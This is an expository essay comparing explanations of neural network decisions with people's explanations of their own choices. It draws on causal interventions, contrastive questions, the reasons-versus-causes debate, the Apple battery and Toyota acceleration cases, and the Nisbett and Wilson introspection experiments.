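# Explaining the Decisions of Neural Networks and of People

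## What it means to explain a decision

To explain a decision is to say why a person or a machine decided one way and not another. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people explain what they do. By the 1980s, computer scientists were working on explanations for expert systems, which follow rules that people write. Their interest revived with the spread of neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples and now help to sort loan applications and read medical scans. Nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows, and its builders often cannot say why it gave a particular output. The field that tries to explain these outputs is called explainable AI. A central concern in the field is that an explanation can sound right and still misdescribe what happened, and this concern also applies to the explanations people give for their own decisions.

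A loan officer reads an applicant's file and refuses her a loan. At another bank, a neural network receives the same details as numbers and outputs "refuse". When she asks why, she may want to know how the officer or the network handles applications in general, what caused this particular refusal, or whether the refusal was justified. What caused a decision may not justify it. For example, the officer may have refused her because he dislikes her accent, even if her debts would have justified the same decision. Philosophers capture part of this difference by separating two kinds of reason. Roughly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, normative reasons favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed, impartial observer, while motivating reasons are the ones that the person acting takes to favour it and that guide her. The applicant's debts could therefore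 be a normative reason for the refusal without having influenced the officer.

### Causes and interventions

To find out what moved him, we need a way to tell a cause from something that merely accompanies the outcome. Many scientists, and philosophers such as James Woodward, use manipulation as the test. If C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. In such a change, called an intervention, someone deliberately alters one factor while holding the others fixed, to see whether the outcome changes. A causal explanation, then, identifies something that produced the outcome and that, if changed, would have changed the outcome.

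The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses the standard example of a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a fall in the barometer's reading and a storm, so the two occur together, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm.

The same thing can happen with a loan. Suppose that the bank's network amounts to one simple rule, with amounts in thousands of dollars a month:

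score = income − 2 × debt payments

The bank lends if the score is 2 or more. The applicant earns 4 and pays 1.5 on her debts, so her score is 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 1, and the output is "refuse". She also sent her form at two in the morning. Suppose the bank refuses seven in ten of the applications that arrive at night and only three in ten of the others, because people with heavy debts sleep badly and often apply at night. If her debt payments were 1 and nothing else changed, her score would be 2 and she would get the loan, so the debts pass the test. The hour fails it because her score would still be 1 if she had applied at noon, even though someone looking at the records might blame the hour.

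The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for the difference. P(refuse | night) is the probability of refusal given that someone *observes* a night-time application, here 0.7. P(refuse | do(night)) is the probability of refusal if someone *sets* the hour to night. It equals the bank's overall refusal rate, because setting the hour removes its link with debt.

Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock count a change as an intervention only if it meets four conditions: it must be the only thing that fixes the factor; it must affect the outcome only through that factor; it must not be caused by something that affects the outcome separately; and it must leave the outcome's other causes unchanged. A drug trial without a placebo violates the second condition, because patients may recover from being treated even if the drug does nothing. With the network, a tester can satisfy all four conditions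 by typing one different number and running the program again. The officer is harder to test. If he sees the same file with one figure changed, he may remember the original or guess what the tester is after, and either would let the change affect his decision by another route.

Critics object that this definition is circular, since an intervention is itself a cause. Its defenders concede that it cannot reduce causation to something simpler. But a tester doesn't need to know beforehand whether the particular link under test exists, so experiments can still discover causes. The definition also counts omissions as causes, which is contested. For example, it counts a gardener's failure to water a plant as a cause of the plant's death, but under some rival theories this is not causation, because nothing physical passes from the gardener to the plant. For loans, counting omissions seems natural,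 since a missing payslip can cause a refusal.

An explanation in this sense answers a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. The pills don't explain why he didn't get pregnant, because he wouldn't have got pregnant without them either. An explanation can also answer such questions only within limits. The force of a spring grows in proportion to its stretch until it is pulled too far, and an account of the network that is right for small changes in debt could likewise fail for large ones.

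### Why this and not that

The applicant's income also passes the test, because raising it from 4 to 5 while her debts stay the same would again bring her score to 2. Her debts and her income are both causes of the refusal, but in conversation people usually want only one cause, and which one depends on the comparison they have in mind. Her sister also earns 4 but pays only 0.5 on debts, so she scores 3 and gets a loan. If the applicant asks "why me and not my sister?", the answer is her debts. Her colleague pays the same 1.5 on debts as she does but earns 6 and also scores 3, so the answer to "why me and not my colleague?" is the applicant's income.

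Philosophers call questions of the form "Why this rather than that?" contrastive, and they call the case that did not happen, or that happened to somebody else, the foil. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton used contrastive questions to explain why one person's explanation can be useless to another. A peasant may blame drought for a famine in India, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to store food. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure may explain why it struck India rather than other countries.

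Lipton proposes that the explanation must cite a cause of the outcome that has no counterpart in the foil. He developed this proposal against an earlier account by David Lewis, which required only a cause of the outcome that would not have caused the foil. For example, Lewis explained why he visited Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 by citing Monash's invitation. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash. Lipton's version handles this case, though he admits that it is too simple, because two real cases seldom differ in just one respect. If the applicant's cousin earns more and owes less than she does, for instance, comparing the two cases gives her no single answer.

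He also remarks that people would ideally compare a case with itself. To learn why Smith fell ill, investigators would want to see the same Smith in a world where he stayed well. Since they can't, they compare him with Jones, who resembles him. Neural networks allow a comparison much closer to this ideal, because their operators can run the same application a thousand times, each with a small change, and see which changes turn the output to "approve".

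Psychological evidence suggests that people ordinarily think about explanations in terms of contrast. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications and found that explanations are contrastive, that people select one or two causes from a great many, with some bias, that they prefer causes to statistics, and that they fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes. Telling the applicant that seven in ten night-time applicants fail would be accurate but would hardly satisfy her. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that people are also more likely to ask for an explanation when something seems abnormal to them. *Explainable AI* (2017), drawing on Lipton, notes that contrastive questions are easier to answer because one needs to know only the difference between two cases, not all the other causes. These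 findings describe what people look for in an explanation, but an explanation can have all of these features and still be false.

### Whether reasons are causes

When asked why he refused the loan, the officer will say that the applicant owes too much and that the bank should not lend to people who may fail to repay. In the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought that these reasons could not be what caused his decision, though it may seem obvious that they were.

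Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished the reasons for an action from its causes. In the *Blue Book*, he imagines asking someone who was told to paint a red patch why he chose this colour. The painter replies that he once saw a sample of it while somebody said the word "red", and that the colour has come to mind ever since. Wittgenstein calls this a cause of the action, not a reason for it. He treats a claim about a cause as a hypothesis, which experience can support or undermine. Giving a reason is more like showing the working of a sum, because the speaker lays out a route that leads to the action. In remarks reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive, he adds that experiments do not produce reasons, though they may discover causes.

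The American philosopher Donald Davidson replied in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), now the first chapter of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He analysed a reason as a pair of mental states: a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. The officer wants to avoid bad loans and believes that refusing her avoids one. Davidson's main argument concerns the word "because". A person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. The officer may believe that her debts are too high, yet refuse her because of her accent. Something must distinguish the reason he acted on from the one he merely had, and Davidson could find no better candidate than causation.

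Most of the paper answers objections. A. I. Melden had argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas a reason is bound up with the description of the action. When a driver raises his arm, giving his reason redescribes the movement as signalling. Davidson answered that people often redescribe events by their causes, as when they call an injury a burn. Others objected that causes require laws, and that no law links reasons to actions. Davidson replied that a law must exist but need not use those terms. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another, the law connecting them need not mention page numbers. A third objection was that people know their own reasons infallibly, but not causes. Davidson replied that people can be wrong about their reasons. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and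 to have him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive led to the poisoning. Experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), later found people mistaken about such influences.

Most philosophers sided with Davidson. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with demolishing the old consensus, to the point that many now regard the causal view as obviously true. But Sandis (2015), in *One Fell Swoop*, argues that the philosophers Davidson dismissed together held quite different positions, and that he overlooked distinctions worth keeping. Glock, in *Reasons for Action*, holds that the real dispute is about Davidson's subjectivist approach to reasons. On that approach, the officer's reason is his belief about her debts, which is a state of the officer, while an opponent might say that the reason is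 the debts themselves.

If Davidson is right, an officer who says "because of her debts" makes the same sort of causal claim as an engineer who says it of the network. Either of them can be wrong, and both claims can be tested by asking whether lower debts would have changed the outcome. On the Wittgensteinian view, the officer is stating what counts in favor of the refusal. No scan of his brain could confirm or refute that, and no inspection of a network could find a reason of this kind, so comparing his reasons with the network's causes would mean comparing answers to different questions. A Wittgensteinian can still ask what caused the officer to refuse, and compare that with what caused the network's decision, but will not expect the officer's reasons to supply the answer. However, it is hard to avoid reading "because" causally, as Davidson does, whenever a person had two reasons and acted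 on only one.

### What is inside a neural network

The bank's rule is a very simple neural network. It takes in three numbers (income, debt payments and the hour), multiplies them by 1, −2 and 0, and adds the results. Those multipliers are parameters, the numbers that training sets in a network.

A realistic network has many such units, arranged in layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a parameter of its own, adds the products together with one further parameter, and applies a fixed operation, often just replacing a negative total with zero:

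a = max(0, p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₀)

Here the x's are the inputs, the p's are parameters, and a is the unit's activation, a number that the network computes internally for each applicant. The first layer's activations are the inputs to the next layer, and so on up to the last layer, which produces the output. Only the activations change from one applicant to the next, since the parameters are fixed.

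Training begins with parameters set more or less at random. The program runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. If debt helps to predict which borrowers default, these shifts move the parameters towards values that make use of debt, even though nobody programmed in a rule about it. The same is true of anything else in the data that helps.

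A language model is a neural network that works on text. Software cuts the text into short pieces, called tokens, and turns each into a list of numbers. The network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A language model produces every sentence this way, including explanations such as "the bank refused her because of her debts".

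An engineer can print every parameter of a network and every activation behind a single refusal, but no such record is available for the officer. Although the printout comes straight from the process that made the decision, Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, judge it too hard to understand and too inefficient to be useful except on the most trivial problems. A reader can see at once from three parameters that the hour has no effect, but when there are billions, no single number is labelled "debt". Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for something, and finding them is itself a research problem.

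A printout also does not show what made a difference and what did not. The philosopher Michael Strevens gives the example of a broken window. A full physical description would include countless influences that affected only how the glass shattered, and an explanation of why it broke at all should leave them out. Most of the activations behind the refusal may likewise have changed the score only slightly. Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation may leave out. Carl Craver regards even the classic model of the nerve impulse as only a sketch of a mechanism, because it describes channels in the cell membrane opening and closing but not the molecular machinery that opens them. His critics answer that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Complete access is still a great advantage, because it lets an engineer intervene inside the network too, by overwriting one activation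 and letting the rest of the computation run.

### Post-hoc, plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is post-hoc if a person, a model or a separate method produces it after the decision. It is plausible if its audience finds it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the decision. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg urged their fellow language-processing researchers to judge faithfulness separately from plausibility, because a human reader's judgement is evidence only of plausibility. For example, "She applied at two in the morning, which suggests desperation" would convince some people, but it does not describe how the bank's network reached its decision.

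Writers often treat "post-hoc" as if it meant "unfaithful". Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) argue in *Aligned explanations in neural networks* that any post-hoc explanation is necessarily a rationalization. Their argument concerns attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Many of these methods alter the input slightly and measure how the output changes. When parts of the input tend to occur together, several sets of scores can fit the same observations equally well, and the network may contain no such scores for the method to recover. For example, a method might highlight the cat in a photograph when the network relied on the litter box beside it.

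This is a good reason to distrust a set of scores, but not every account given after the fact. Suppose a clerk writes, a day after the refusal, that the applicant's debt payments caused it and that she would have had the loan if they had been at 1 instead of 1.5. The note is post-hoc, but rerunning the network shows that it is true. It is a faithful explanation, though it covers only one change to one application. The officer's account of his own decision can be faithful in the same way, if the debts led him to refuse.

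Building the explanation into the decision doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. Lobet and Chiaromonte propose networks that first compute a score for each part of an image and then add up the scored parts to get the output, so the scores directly produce the decision. One version classified simple shapes with high accuracy, but its scores picked out the relevant parts of the picture hardly better than chance. They had to redesign the component that computes the scores before the scores made sense to people.

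How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends partly on its use. Sheh and Monteath think a service robot may do better to give its user an explanation she will accept than a true one, provided the explanation fits the behaviour she is likely to see. For forensic work and legal compliance, they want the true reason. A refused loan belongs with the legal cases, especially where the law requires the lender to explain its decision.

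## Cars and smartphones that their users only partly understand

The applicant who wants to know why the bank's network refused her probably couldn't explain how her phone or her car works, but she uses both. Some people argue that we can likewise rely on neural networks without having them explained to us. Whether that follows depends on who does understand cars and phones, and how well.

### How well people understand everyday devices

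*The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, reported twelve studies of how well people judge their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the basic design. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how the thing works. They rated their understanding again, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and gave another rating. Finally, they read a short expert explanation and used it to judge how much they had known at the start.

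The first study had only sixteen participants, all students at Yale. Their average rating fell by about one point after they tried to explain. Later groups, including students at a less selective university, showed similar drops. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, adds that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. Rozenblit and Keil called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth: people believe they can explain how things work in more detail than they can. General overconfidence doesn't account for it, because people judged their knowledge of capital cities, film plots and recipes much more accurately.

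Ratings could also fall because people misinterpreted the question at first, rather than because they had overestimated their understanding. They may say they understand a zipper because they know what it does, and only later discover that the experimenters were asking how its teeth fit together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker. They want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves.

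Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tested this possibility on 83 undergraduates, who had to explain a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Some first rated their general understanding, as in the original study, while others rated how well they understood the physical workings. In the second group, the drop disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zipper, so part of the illusion comes from a vague question. The clearer question made people's estimates more modest but didn't improve their explanations. Some participants also compared each device with similar objects before explaining it, which was meant to draw out deeper knowledge, but their explanations stayed shallow.

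In *The science of cycology* (2006), the psychologist Rebecca Lawson measured people's knowledge without relying on their own ratings of it. She gave 81 people, most of whom seldom or never cycled, a sketch of an incomplete bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. About 44 per cent made at least one mistake that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. Many ran the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. When they only had to pick the right picture out of four, 40 per cent still went wrong, so poor drawing wasn't the main problem. Before a second group of 94 people drew, Lawson told them to think about what the pedals and chain do, but 60 per cent still made a mistake in the drawing. Among 68 cycling enthusiasts, the figure was 9 per cent.

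Almost all of the non-cyclists had learned to ride. When Lawson let another 58 people look at a real bicycle while they drew, their error rate was only 16 per cent. This fits Keil's proposal that the illusion arises partly because people mistake what they can see in an object in front of them for what they already know about it. He also proposed that people confuse different levels of detail. Someone who knows that the brakes stop the car feels that she understands braking, and may not notice that she knows nothing about brake lines or brake pads. Keil added that people get little practice at finding gaps in their explanations, because they rarely have to explain how things work and it is hard to tell when an explanation is complete.

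### Relying on someone else who knows

People manage despite these gaps because they can turn to others. A driver doesn't need to understand the brake lines if a mechanic does, and the mechanic doesn't need to know how to make brake fluid. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, argues that scientists depend on this division of cognitive labour as much as everyone else. For example, most researchers who study thinking with brain scanners have only a modest understanding of how the scanner's signals become the final images, and they trust the physicists and programmers who do know. Those specialists rely on others in turn, so each piece of research depends on a branching network of people.

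Knowing whom to rely on takes some skill. Keil remarks that neuroscientists do not consult astrologers about the brain, however earnest the astrologers are, and he thinks that even young children have some sense of which kinds of expertise are worth having. But relying on other people's knowledge can lead people to mistake it for their own. The cognitive scientists Steven Sloman and Philip Fernbach blame the illusion of understanding partly on this confusion, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *The Knowledge Illusion* (2017), an article about their book of the same name. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the confusion will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get.

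People may also be wrong to think that anybody understands how these devices work. Ylikoski points out that a scientist usually isn't competent to test work outside her own field, so she judges it by reputation and other indirect signs. Her confidence in the people who do that work isn't evidence of what they understand. A phone owner is in the same position when judging what the manufacturer understands.

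### The iPhone slowdowns

In late 2016, owners of the iPhone 6 and 6s complained that their phones were switching off without warning while the battery still showed charge. Apple released an update to the phone's operating system, iOS 10.2.1, in January 2017. The following month it said the update had greatly reduced the shutdowns, but did not explain how. During 2017 some owners noticed that their phones had slowed down. Many blamed the newest version of iOS, and others suspected Apple of slowing old phones to sell new ones.

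That December, a user of the discussion site Reddit reported an experiment on his own iPhone 6s. The phone scored 1,466 on the single-core processor test in Geekbench, a program that times a set of standard calculations. After he replaced the worn battery, it scored 2,526, an increase of 72 per cent. This was close to an intervention in the sense used earlier, since he changed one part and kept the rest of the phone. But he tested only one phone, and the result did not show how a worn battery could slow down a processor.

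John Poole, whose company makes Geekbench, then looked at the scores that many owners had uploaded. Under iOS 10.2, the scores for the iPhone 6s clustered around one value. Under 10.2.1, further clusters appeared at lower values, and they were more pronounced under 11.2. Scores for the iPhone 7 changed in a similar way, but only under 11.2. If worn batteries had slowed phones directly, the scores should have declined gradually as the batteries aged, whichever version of iOS the phones ran. Poole concluded that Apple had changed iOS to limit a phone's speed once its battery had deteriorated past some point.

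His data were observational, and owners who update promptly may differ from those who don't. But the two pieces of evidence support each other, because a bad update alone could not explain why a new battery restored the speed, and ageing batteries could not explain why the pattern changed between versions.

Apple confirmed the explanation on 20 December. Old lithium-ion batteries sometimes cannot supply the peak current a processor needs, especially when they are cold or low on charge, and the phone then shuts down to protect its electronics. The update prevented this by limiting these peaks, which slowed some phones. Eight days later Apple apologised for how it had communicated, cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29, and promised software to show owners their battery's condition. In 2020 it agreed to pay up to $500 million to settle a US class action, without admitting wrongdoing,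 and the French authorities fined it €25 million for failing to tell customers.

Outsiders had found the cause of the slowdown without seeing Apple's code. They could not find out why Apple had done it, because the same update could have been meant to prevent shutdowns or to sell new phones, and no benchmark could distinguish the two motives. Apple has always denied the commercial motive. The division of cognitive labour had worked in one respect, because Apple's engineers had written the feature and knew what it did. The only reason owners did not know was that the company had not told them.

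### Toyota and unintended acceleration

With Toyota, it was less clear that anybody knew why some cars had suddenly accelerated. In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, sped out of control near San Diego after a floor mat trapped its accelerator pedal. It crashed, killing four people. Over the following months Toyota recalled millions of cars because a mat could trap the pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Many drivers who reported sudden acceleration thought neither explanation fitted their case, and people began to suspect the electronics. These cars use sensors and a computer, rather than a cable, to connect the pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls how much air enters the engine. The sensors measure the position of the pedal and the computer opens the throttle, so a fault in the computer could in principle open it when nobody had pressed the pedal.

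The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA engineers to investigate. They examined more than 280,000 lines of software and exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation to see whether it disturbed the controls. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic flaw that could produce the large throttle openings seen in dangerous high-speed incidents. NHTSA concluded that trapped and sticking pedals were the only known causes, and that in many of the remaining cases the driver had probably mistaken the accelerator for the brake. Data recorders supported this explanation, showing no braking in more than half of 58 crashes that the agency had examined.

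NASA's conclusion was more guarded than the headlines. The engineers wrote that they had not found proof against the electronics, but that this did not rule out the electronics as a possible cause of such an incident. They had identified two sensor faults that could together open the throttle, though they found no sign in the warranty records that this had happened on the road.

Two years later, in *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), an Oklahoma jury heard a different account of the same software. In 2007 Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Toyota Camry when it crashed at the end of a highway exit, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a specialist in the software that runs inside machines, testified for the plaintiffs. He and his colleagues had spent many months reading Toyota's source code in a guarded room.

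Barr testified that the engine computer divided its work among small programs called tasks, and that one task both set the throttle and ran several of the safety checks. A computer's memory holds data as ones and zeros, and a disturbance can occasionally flip one of them. According to Barr, a single flip in the wrong place could stop this task. The throttle might then stay open, and the checks that should have caught the problem would have stopped too. He also described the code as tangled, with more than 10,000 variables that any part of the program could change, which makes it very hard to trace what affects what.

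NASA's engineers had believed that the computer's main memory could detect and correct flipped bits. Barr testified that the memory in the 2005 Camry had no such protection, and that Toyota had given NASA the wrong information. If he was right, the engineers were mistaken in the way that Ylikoski describes, because they had the code but relied on Toyota for a fact about the hardware.

The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The verdict did not end the technical dispute, since a civil jury only has to decide what is more likely than not. Engineers working with Barr had stopped the task in a test car, and the throttle had stayed open. This is good evidence that such a fault *can* cause unintended acceleration, but not that it did so in Bookout's car. No one could check, because a flipped bit leaves no trace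 once the computer has lost power. Toyota maintained that the software was not to blame and that nobody had reproduced the problem under real driving conditions, and NHTSA did not withdraw its conclusion. When Toyota agreed in 2014 to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation, the charge concerned misleading statements about the mats and pedals, not the software.

Two groups of specialists could read every line of the same program, yet they disagreed about what it could do, even though people had designed and documented the machine. Neuroscientists had a similar difficulty when they tried their methods on an old microprocessor whose every connection was known. Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability that comes in degrees, chiefly the ability to say correctly what would happen if things were different. By that measure, the specialists' understanding was incomplete. Toyota's engineers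 could say what the throttle would do for any pedal position in normal operation, but they could not say with the same assurance what it would do after every possible memory fault.

### The argument from everyday machines

The argument for trusting neural networks is that people reasonably rely on cars and phones they do not understand. It can therefore be reasonable to rely on something without understanding it, so not understanding neural networks is no reason to avoid relying on them.

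The argument is weak because its "we" groups owners with engineers. Owners can reasonably rely on cars they don't understand largely because engineers do understand them. The engineers who build neural networks often lack that knowledge. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that the Toyota case shows car engineers to be partly ignorant too, and that people went on driving Toyotas. The difference between a car and a network is therefore one of degree, and its size depends on the information and tools available to the makers.

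Carmakers begin with a specification of what each part should do. The throttle should follow the pedal, and if it opens by itself, people agree that something is wrong, even when they disagree about the cause. The builders of the bank's network can specify that it should predict who will repay, and can measure how often it succeeds, but they have no specification of what score this applicant should get. If the network refuses her because of some odd combination of details, they cannot compare the refusal with a design and call it a malfunction.

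Cars and phones also have parts that people can remove and test separately. The Reddit user could suspect the battery and replace it because a battery has one job and does it in a known way. An engineer can alter a single activation in a network just as easily, but nobody designed that activation to do a particular job, so she has to discover what it does before she can learn much from the result. This advantage has limits even in cars. Barr complained that the thousands of shared variables in Toyota's software made its parts too hard to separate.

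A network's source code is often short, and the bank's network would have much the same code as one that sorted photographs, because the differences between them are in their parameters. When Apple's engineers slowed the phones, they wrote instructions that another engineer could find and read. If training has led a network to treat night-time applicants harshly, there may be no such instructions to find.

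Carmakers have decades of warranty claims, complaints and crash data, and NHTSA could draw on all of these. Most neural networks have been in use for a much shorter time, and companies often replace them with new versions. But a bank that has kept the network's parameters and the application can rerun a refusal exactly, which nobody could do with the crash of Bookout's Camry. An investigator with those records may therefore be in a better position to explain a single decision than the investigators of the crash were to explain it.

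Companies can be held liable whatever they sell, and both Apple and Toyota paid heavily. The threat of liability gives makers a reason to look for faults before their customers find them, which is partly why it is sensible for a customer to rely on a machine she can't judge. A court can also hold a bank responsible for its neural network, but a defect is harder to prove when there is no specification of how the product should have behaved.

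Given these differences, the example of cars supports only a limited conclusion. It is a mistake to demand that every user of a neural network understand it, since no one demands this of drivers, but the example does not show that nobody needs to understand it.

### Whether a good record is enough

Some defenders would reply that this gives engineers too much credit. Most drivers know nothing about specifications or source code. They trust brakes because brakes have worked for them and for millions of other people, and they would keep trusting them even if there were no brake engineers left. Doctors also prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. On this view, trust comes mostly from testing and track record, and a neural network can earn it in the same way.

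A record of reliable performance can give users good reason to trust a machine they only partly understand. Engineers crash-test cars even though they know the physics well. Neural networks are unusually easy to test, since a computer can run a million invented loan applications in less time than it takes to set up one crash. Testers can also calculate how strong the evidence from a record is. If a machine fails with probability p on each trial, and trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. A thousand trials without a failure therefore give a tester reasonable confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

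The same formula shows how much driving it takes to rule out rare failures. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied it to self-driving cars. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, the cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a single death. Any test that a manufacturer can afford could easily miss a fault like the one Barr described, which needs one particular bit to flip. Barr looked for it by reading the code and working out what would follow.

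The calculation also assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. The iPhone 6s performed well when it was new, and tests with fresh batteries would not have revealed the shutdowns, however many were run. Someone who knew how lithium-ion batteries age could have predicted that old ones would have trouble with peak demand. Suppose a bank's network used the hour of an application as a stand-in for heavy debts. Its record would be good until the bank began advertising to hospital nurses, who apply at night because they work shifts. A tester could have caught this with a few invented applications, but only if she had thought the hour might matter. A tester who understands a system knows which cases to try and which parts of its old record still apply.

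A record is useful only if failures show up in it. People easily notice when a phone shuts down. A bank learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have. If its neural network wrongly refuses 500 reliable borrowers, the repayment figures won't show it, and the bank may go on believing that the network is excellent.

For many purposes, people can rely on a system they only partly understand if it has a long record under familiar conditions and its failures are visible. Few people need to know how a phone recognises faces in their photographs. But the refused loan applicant is asking for the reason behind one decision. Even if she were told, truthfully, that the network is right 95 times in 100, she would not know whether it refused her because of her debts or because of the time of day.

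## How well people know why they chose

Nobody can rerun the loan officer's decision the way an engineer can rerun the bank's network, so the usual way to find out why he refused the applicant is to ask him. His answer may be sincere but wrong. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested such answers by setting up choices whose causes they partly control and asking people why they chose as they did.

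### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known of these tests was a consumer survey described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no, often looking worried, as if they had misheard the question or the interviewer were mad. The researchers found the effect by accident during a failed attempt to influence people with scent.

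Using identical stockings rules out most of the reasons a shopper might give. If she says she liked the knit, she may well have, but the other three pairs had the same knit, so it cannot explain why she chose this pair.

In a second study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, learning the relevant pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all could still recall the words, but they almost never gave the word pairs as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

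Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart to reach one while holding the other. The hardest solution was to tie something heavy to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that his hint had helped. Some people had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, which he knew from other trials didn't help. All of these people credited the twirling and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

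### Explaining oneself with a general theory

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behaviour by judging how plausible it is that a given thing would cause a given response, not by consulting a memory of what went on in their minds. People base these judgements on general theories of what makes people act, most of which they share with everybody around them. On this account, they will identify the real cause correctly if they noticed it and it seems plausible.

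Suppose a woman says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson would suspect that she asked herself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that her worst enemies were not in the room. Her answer may be true, but a stranger could have guessed it. So a correct explanation is not in itself evidence of introspection, which means reporting one's own mental states through access that outside observers lack.

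Nisbett and Wilson did accept that people have privileged knowledge of some things, such as what they are feeling, planning or paying attention to. But they thought people confuse these mental contents with the processes that produce them. For example, an acquaintance claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They pointed out that this did not explain how he had remembered his uncle's surname.

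If the thesis is right, outsiders should explain a person's judgements about as well as the person does. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. The researchers measured each detail's real effect by comparing the ratings of readers whose files included it with those of readers whose files did not. Other women guessed these effects without seeing a file.

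The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, at 0.98. Neither group did well on the other qualities, and they tended to make the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a report as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider with a general description of the situation.

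This standard is hard for experts to meet. Earlier studies had found that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say, at least roughly, which indicators they relied on. Nisbett and Wilson replied that these people had learned in training which indicators they were supposed to use, and could have listed them before seeing any cases. Similarly, banks train their staff to look at debt, so the loan officer would probably name the applicant's debts whether or not they had influenced him.

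### Objections to the experiments

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, doubt that position itself caused the shoppers' choices. The shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before. If so, they were asked about the wrong cause, and it was reasonable for them to deny that position mattered. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested something similar, that shoppers habitually look around before choosing.

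Position would still pass the test of intervention, because moving a pair to the right-hand end would make people more likely to choose it, though only by changing the order in which they looked. The objection makes the denials more understandable, but it does not make a shopper right to credit the knit. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that Newell and Shanks understate the wider evidence for unconscious influences.

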